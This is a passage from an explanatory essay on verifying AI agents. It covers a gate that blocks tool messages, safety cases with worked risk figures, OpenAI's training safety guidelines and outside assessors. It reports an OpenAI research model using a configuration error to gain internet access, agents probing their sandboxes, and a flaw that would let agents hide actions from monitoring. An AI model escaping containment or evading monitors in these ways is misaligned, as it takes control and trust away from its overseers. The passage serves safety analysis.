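More data helps less when people respond to the agent, as with the pedestrians in the corridor example, or when an adversary looks for whatever the world model leaves out. The specification can't fill these gaps, because it can refer only to quantities in that model.

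### Verifying the parts around the model

Supporters of formal methods can reply that many useful guarantees don't require a model of society. Engineers can verify the parts of an agent they wrote themselves, including its code, its permissions and the interfaces through which it acts.

A gate between an agent and its tools could work like the shield in the corridor, blocking every outgoing message once the agent has opened a confidential file. The gate has only two states, so a verifier can check every case. The guarantee holds for any weights and any text in the context, because it doesn't depend on which tool calls the model writes. The approving agents in MaMa's designs don't provide this guarantee, because each is a language model that an attacker may be able to manipulate.

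Such proofs exist for more than toy programs. A machine-checked proof from 2009 shows that seL4, an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines, behaves as its specification requires, assuming the hardware works correctly. The kernel is tiny compared with a language model, but it controls what every other program on the computer can access.

The guarantee for the gate depends on every message passing through it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. While strengthening its defences afterwards, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found several unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, and could let an attacker run code on affected systems. A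 proof about the gate's two states would not cover such a flaw in other software on the same computer.

The gate also can't check whether a permitted action is the right one. An agent with permission to make payments can pay the wrong person without breaking any access rule. Stricter rules make the agent less useful. The agent in the example can't even confirm a meeting after it opens one confidential file. The designer will want exceptions for harmless messages, but deciding which messages are harmless usually requires another language model, and the proof doesn't cover that model's decisions.

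### Safety cases

A developer who can prove some claims and only test others needs a way to combine the proofs and test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case divides an overall claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. The evidence can be a proof for some claims and a test result for others.

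The gate can serve as an example. Suppose the overall claim is that the agent sends confidential material outside the company in at most 0.1% of tasks, and that one task in ten involves a confidential file. The argument needs three supporting claims:

- The gate blocks every message after the agent opens a file with a "confidential" label. A proof about the code supports this.
- The program that labels files misses at most 1% of confidential ones. A test in which it labels 299 such files without an error supports this with 95% confidence.
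- No message can leave without passing through the gate. The evidence is that a team of attackers tried to find another route and failed.

Multiplying 10% by 1% gives the required 0.1%, even if the agent tries to send every file it opens. But the evidence for the third claim doesn't provide a probability. The second claim also assumes that the agent opens files regardless of their labels. An agent that can see which files lack a label could search those for confidential material, and the average miss rate would then be a poor estimate of the risk. A reviewer can find these weaknesses because the argument states each claim separately.

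On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This applies safety cases to the gradient procedure itself, whereas earlier ones would have concerned the finished system. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

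*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes OpenAI's guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. Under them, developers should review their training data for tasks in which a model could earn reward by cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Developers should also use versions of the model from the training run to attack its sandbox, and store unalterable records of what agents do.

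OpenAI's training safety guidelines also set out who can stop a run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that a staff member outside the group that wrote the safety case prepares a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

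These reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, said in The Atlantic that the company was not taking enough care as it moved from launch to launch. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his view that OpenAI and its competitors lack the redundancy and rigour of nuclear plants. The blogger thezvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be far better than current practice.

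### Developments since October 2026

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off their internet access. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be confident in a model's alignment. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape containment.

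OpenAI describes this as defence in depth, in which other layers still protect against harm if one fails. The extra layers help less if they tend to fail on the same actions. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. If half of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three, about 5% get through.

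In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, identified in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An agent that did this would defeat every safeguard that relies on the same records. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

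Outside assessors are now examining some of the claims in OpenAI's safety cases. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Goodfire and two other research organisations, Apollo Research and Transluce. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part, for which a team of six will spend four months inside the company. The team will assess whether:

1. training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions;
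2. strong tests and simulated attacks fail to bring out such behaviour;
3. the model has not attempted subversion during internal use;
4. monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors detect every attempt, 10,000 independent sessions without an alert support an upper limit of about 0.03% on the rate of attempts. If monitors detect only half, the limit is about 0.06%, and if nobody knows the detection rate, the sessions establish no limit. GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability is therefore a problem for any safety case that cites a clean monitoring record.

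Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

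Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can monitor the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but it computed them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.
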